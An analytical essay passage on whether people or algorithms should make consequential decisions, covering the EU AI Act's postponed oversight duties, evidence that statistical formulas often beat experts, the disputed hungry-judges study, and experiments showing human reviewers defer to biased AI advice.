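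Such a system would probably be classed as high-risk under the AI Act if the AMS built it today, because it would help allocate public support. Whether the old regression model would count as AI under the Act is debatable, and Kopf said that one would now probably use AI instead. The AMS would have to train the advisers who oversee the system, tell job-seekers about it and explain its role to anyone who felt wronged. Job-seekers would gain a good deal from this compared with 2020, but they would have to wait, because the EU has since postponed most of these duties.

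### The Digital Omnibus and what applies now

The Digital Humanism Initiative, which continues the work of the Vienna workshop, has campaigned for the AI Act even though the Act permits more than the manifesto does. Its *Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, issued in 2023 during the final negotiations, supported the Act as the Commission had proposed it and Parliament had backed it. The initiative worried mainly that some member states would make the rules for powerful general-purpose models unenforceable and leave a few large companies to regulate themselves. The statement does not mention the human-decision rule. Supporting the Act is still consistent with the manifesto, since a law that falls short of the manifesto can be much better than self-regulation.

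Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), who are close to the digital humanism movement, find in *Between Principle and Practice* that the Act only partially fulfils the movement's vision, despite its attention to fundamental rights. They assessed the Act against a set of principles by Erich Prem, which concern matters such as the co-evolution of people and technology, the protection of democracy and the differences between humans and machines. They did not test it against Werthner's rule, so their finding is not evidence that the Act should have reserved decisions for people.

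In 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative defended the Act before the European Parliament. According to its *News, Events, and Highlights*, it presented Petition No 0710/2025 there on 16 July, on AI regulation and the EU's laws on digital services and markets. The petition asked the EU to resist pressure from large technology companies and the US government, and the Initiative reports that the Petitions Committee supported it unanimously.

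On 13 November 2025, the Digital Humanism Initiative published *Good News and Alarming News*, six days before the Commission was to propose changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Initiative had not yet seen the text, so its objection was conditional. It would take action if the package weakened or postponed key parts of the Act.

The postponement came. Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive.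 The main dates for consequential decisions are now these:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act bans on social scoring and on crime prediction from profiles | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86), formally | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight and deployer duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
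| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation is in force, but it covers only high-risk systems from Annex III, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant probably couldn't rely on the right before then.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers may keep selling new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the oversight duties, and apparently without having to give applicants an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline.

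The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must still support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The duty covers ordinary caseworkers who use a system. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26 will protect only people affected by high-risk systems.

The new regulation does not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, but in a companion proposal of November 2025 the Commission suggested rewriting the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would move the GDPR further from Werthner's rule, because a bank would no longer have to consider whether a loan officer could decide instead. Until the end of 2027, Article 22 and the SCHUFA test are the main EU protection for someone denied a loan or a job by an automated decision.

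## Whether people decide better and whether human review works

Werthner himself has raised a serious objection to the human-decision rule. In *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated*, an essay from about 2021, he, Neidhardt and their colleague Stefan Woltran quote the rule and call it obvious that people should make "long reaching and fundamental decisions". But they concede that rather simple statistical models seem to outperform people, even experts, particularly in long-term decisions. They conclude that the question is "how and when to combine humans and machines".

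The essay's effect on the rule depends largely on how "when" is read. If a machine should always advise and a person always decide, the essay only explains why the manifesto allows decision support. If machines should sometimes decide alone, the essay qualifies the rule. It leaves this open, but Werthner restated the rule without exceptions in 2024, so he probably did not mean to limit it. The research behind the concession counts against the rule more than the essay does, because it mostly compares experts with formulas, and the experts rarely do better.

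### Formulas against experts

The essay cites Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, who compared predictions about people made by experts, who think over the facts, sometimes with colleagues, with predictions made by equations, which combine the facts in a fixed way. When Meehl published his review in 1954, there were about 20 studies comparing the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the equation did at least as well as the experts in every one. In a typical study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after an interview, personality tests and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

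Grove later gathered 136 studies that compared experts with formulas, on outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to parole violations. He counted one as clearly better only if the gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. Their training and experience made little difference.

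In nearly half the studies, following Werthner's rule would have reduced accuracy little or not at all, so an institution with other reasons to want a human decider could have used one. The studies also cover only predictions that someone could later check, not questions such as whether a family meets the legal conditions for a benefit. But the results do weaken the black-box objection, since many of the formulas that outperformed people simply added up points, and a clerk could explain them.

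Grove and Meehl also argue that using both methods does not avoid the choice between them. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that she will do badly, the school still has to admit or reject her. Any combination therefore needs a rule for disagreements, and under the manifesto the human judgment prevails.

Their article describes the opposite arrangement in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists rated patients on 30 features, and a fixed scale combined the ratings into a forecast. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's own forecasts were right for about 45%. One old study with such a wide gap proves little by itself, but it suggests that people may be more useful for making observations than for combining them. In decision support, the machine usually summarizes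 the information first and the person draws the conclusion.

A popular proposal is that people should decide the unclear cases. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, considers human judgement indispensable in lending for this reason. The argument is convincing when a case is unclear because the file is incomplete, since a loan officer can ring the applicant and ask, but less so when the facts are all there and the outcome is just hard to predict. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts reliably did better, but found nothing obvious in common among the eight studies in which experts came out ahead.

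### The hungry judges

The essay cites a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of Israeli parole hearings to support its claim that irrelevant factors influence people. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the study covered 1,112 decisions by eight judges over 50 days. A prisoner's chance of success was about 65% at the start of a session, fell almost to zero before the judge's food break and returned to about 65% afterwards. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse.

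Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon challenged this. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered a different explanation. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will push more of the favourable ones into the next session. Glöckner simulated an error-free judge who did this, and the rulings showed a similar drop. His explanation depends mainly on judges having some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and his colleagues maintain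 that judges knew no details of it. Glöckner also found the original effect suspiciously large, and Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and argues that no psychological mechanism could produce it.

The newest evidence partly supports the finding. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. Legal representation did not account for the decline, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. Two of the four researchers worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The order of cases probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the famous figures suggest.

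Even if the effect is real, it's a poor argument for replacing judges. Meier and colleagues point out that compulsory breaks might prevent it. Chatziathanasiou objects especially to writers who use the study to promote AI in courts, because it makes the existing system look worse than the evidence warrants. Werthner and his co-authors make a more modest point, for which ethnic disparities would have been a more worrying example. *Access to Justice via Parole*, an analysis of 2,361 Israeli cases, found that prisoners from the minority group had lower odds of parole once the researchers accounted for other factors. More breaks would probably not fix that disparity, and a model trained on those rulings could reproduce it.

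### Why accuracy doesn't settle who decides

Suppose a formula estimates that a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending. Whether to release him depends on how his freedom is weighed against the risk to other people, which a better forecast can't settle. Parliament could set a cut-off of, say, 25% and let a program apply it. That would settle the conflict of values in advance for ordinary cases, but not for a dying prisoner with a 30% risk, unless the legislators had anticipated such a case. Accuracy doesn't affect the accountability argument either, since a prisoner may be owed a justification from a person, even one who forecasts less accurately than a formula.

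Following that principle can do serious harm, however. If a formula gets 60 forecasts in 100 right and a judge gets 50, relying on the judge means ten more mistakes. Some of those mistakes keep harmless people in prison, and others release people who go on to hurt someone. A harmless prisoner would presumably rather be free than have a judge who can explain why he isn't.

The obvious solution is to let the formula make the forecast and have the judge weigh it against everything else, much as the manifesto describes decision support. This loses little accuracy as long as the judge trusts good forecasts and notices bad ones.

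### What people do with a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that people are not very good at reviewing an AI's recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would catch discrimination. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. Participants were just as likely to follow either system, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit of the Centre that ran the study. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

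So the choice of system changed the outcome, and the reviewers did not make up for a bad system. In interviews afterwards, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests before fairness. This matters for the rule because a recruiter can have full authority over a decision and still not want to use it for the applicant's benefit.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different ethnic groups for 16 occupations. Participants with no AI advice, or with neutral advice, picked the groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Nobody's career depended on this online exercise, so real recruiters might take more care, but they might also be under more time pressure.

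People overrule good advice as well as follow bad advice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate.

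This partly answers the essay's question of when to combine people and machines, at least if only accuracy counts. A human decider makes the result more accurate if she is better than the system, and less accurate if the system is better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since, so people presumably improve accuracy on fewer tasks now. Defenders of the rule will increasingly have to rely on reasons other than accuracy.

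Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In routine office work, people may stop deciding altogether. Elin Wihlborg and colleagues (2016) interviewed officials at a Swedish agency where a system proposed decisions on benefits. The officials were formally responsible for each decision, but they saw themselves as go-betweens between the system and the applicant. They reasoned that the system had used all the information entered, so there could be no doubt about its proposal.

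### Review as an excuse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, draws on such findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm because the agency and the vendor can both point to the official who has the last word. A safeguard that doesn't work may therefore do more harm than none, since it removes a reason not to buy the system.

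The Austrian job-seeker algorithm shows how this could happen. A court accepted it because advisers could override it, though they had barely had a chance to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns what overseers can do, has the same weakness.

Whether Green is right about a particular rule depends on what would happen without it. If the agency would otherwise fully automate the decision, even a careless reviewer will catch a few absurd results. If it would otherwise not use the algorithm at all, requiring human review may do more harm than good. The manifesto's rule is vulnerable to this criticism because it covers who makes the decision but not whether the machine is fit to advise them.

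Even reviewers who are bad at spotting errors may be useful. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, argues that human oversight can serve fairness by providing accountability and empathy as well as by correcting bias. A caseworker who can't tell that a score is biased may still notice that an applicant misunderstood the form. But to do so she has to meet the applicant, or at least read what he wrote, and an office that introduced the software to save time may not let her.

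The person who makes the final decision can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person who decides only in name can absorb responsibility to protect the company that built the system or the managers who bought it. Under the manifesto, a caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation is the one who must answer for it, even if her managers gave her only two minutes per file.

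Werthner's demand for accountability then means blaming the people it was supposed to make careful for decisions they had no real chance to make. This is unfair, and it is also ineffective, because punishing them doesn't change the score or the time limit. The demand is defensible only if people answer for what they actually control, which makes the managers responsible for the two-minute limit and the developer for the score.

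### Decisions too fast for people

Some systems act too fast for even a token human review. Dodig-Crnkovic points to systems that act within milliseconds, such as an automated intersection manager that controls when driverless cars may cross. In finance, software increasingly monitors trading algorithms for market abuse. Requiring a person to approve each step would make these systems useless.

Her solution is to assign responsibility by role rather than by closeness to the decision. Designers are responsible for the limits and safeguards they build in, operators for monitoring and intervening where they can, and institutions for supervision and redress. The machine has a task but no moral responsibility. On this view, people can remain accountable for a system even if they never see its individual decisions.

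That is a sensible way to run a road junction, but it gives up the rule that humans decide in favour of the accountability that was supposed to follow from it. The manifesto requires both. When a system can't provide both, the question is whether it needs to be so fast. A car braking for a child can't wait for approval, and people would die if automatic brakes were banned. But a parole decision doesn't have to be made in a millisecond. Welfare offices and employers usually work fast because it is cheaper, so speed is a weak excuse for leaving people out of most of the decisions the manifesto covers.

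Weapons are the hard case, because a fast enemy can force a choice between keeping decisions human and keeping up. Dodig-Crnkovic treats warfare as a hard test for any scheme that spreads responsibility across designers, operators and institutions. Werthner's support for a ban implies that such a scheme is not enough for decisions to kill. If so, the only way to keep those decisions human is to give up the weapon, preferably under an agreement that also binds the enemy.

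### How to make review work better

The experiments mostly test people who see the machine's advice before they decide. Institutions could instead have officials record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Their 199 participants had to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

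Judging first also leaves a record. An agency can count how often officials changed their minds after seeing the score, and how often they were right to. These figures would have helped the Austrian court, and would help a bank show whether its loan officers draw strongly on a credit score. The drawback is that officials have to do the full work on every file, so the software no longer saves much time. An agency that finds this unacceptable probably didn't intend to have people make the decisions.

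Officials also need to be able to overrule the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and telling them the system's level of confidence and what drove the result when they decide. They should also be able to override it without damaging their careers, even if their employer measures how many files they close. Just warning people about a system's limits is much easier, but Chatziathanasiou cites an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača in which such warnings had very little effect.

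Cases known to be wrong can be used to test reviewers as well as train them. If an agency slips 50 faulty recommendations into a month's files and its staff catch five, it learns that its reviewers miss most faulty recommendations. The test is harder to build where people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, which a software provider may define by a statistical measure, whereas EU discrimination law depends heavily on context. If a recruiter accepts a disputed ranking, it is difficult to prove whether they deferred to the machine or agreed with it.

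If reviewers fail such tests, the institution should fix the system or not use it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. This puts the burden of proof on the people who can refuse to buy the software. The Joint Research Centre's results support starting with the system, since a fairer system improved decisions in a way that reviewers alone did not. Green's proposal also fits the manifesto's interest in public control better than the manifesto's own rule about individual decisions does.
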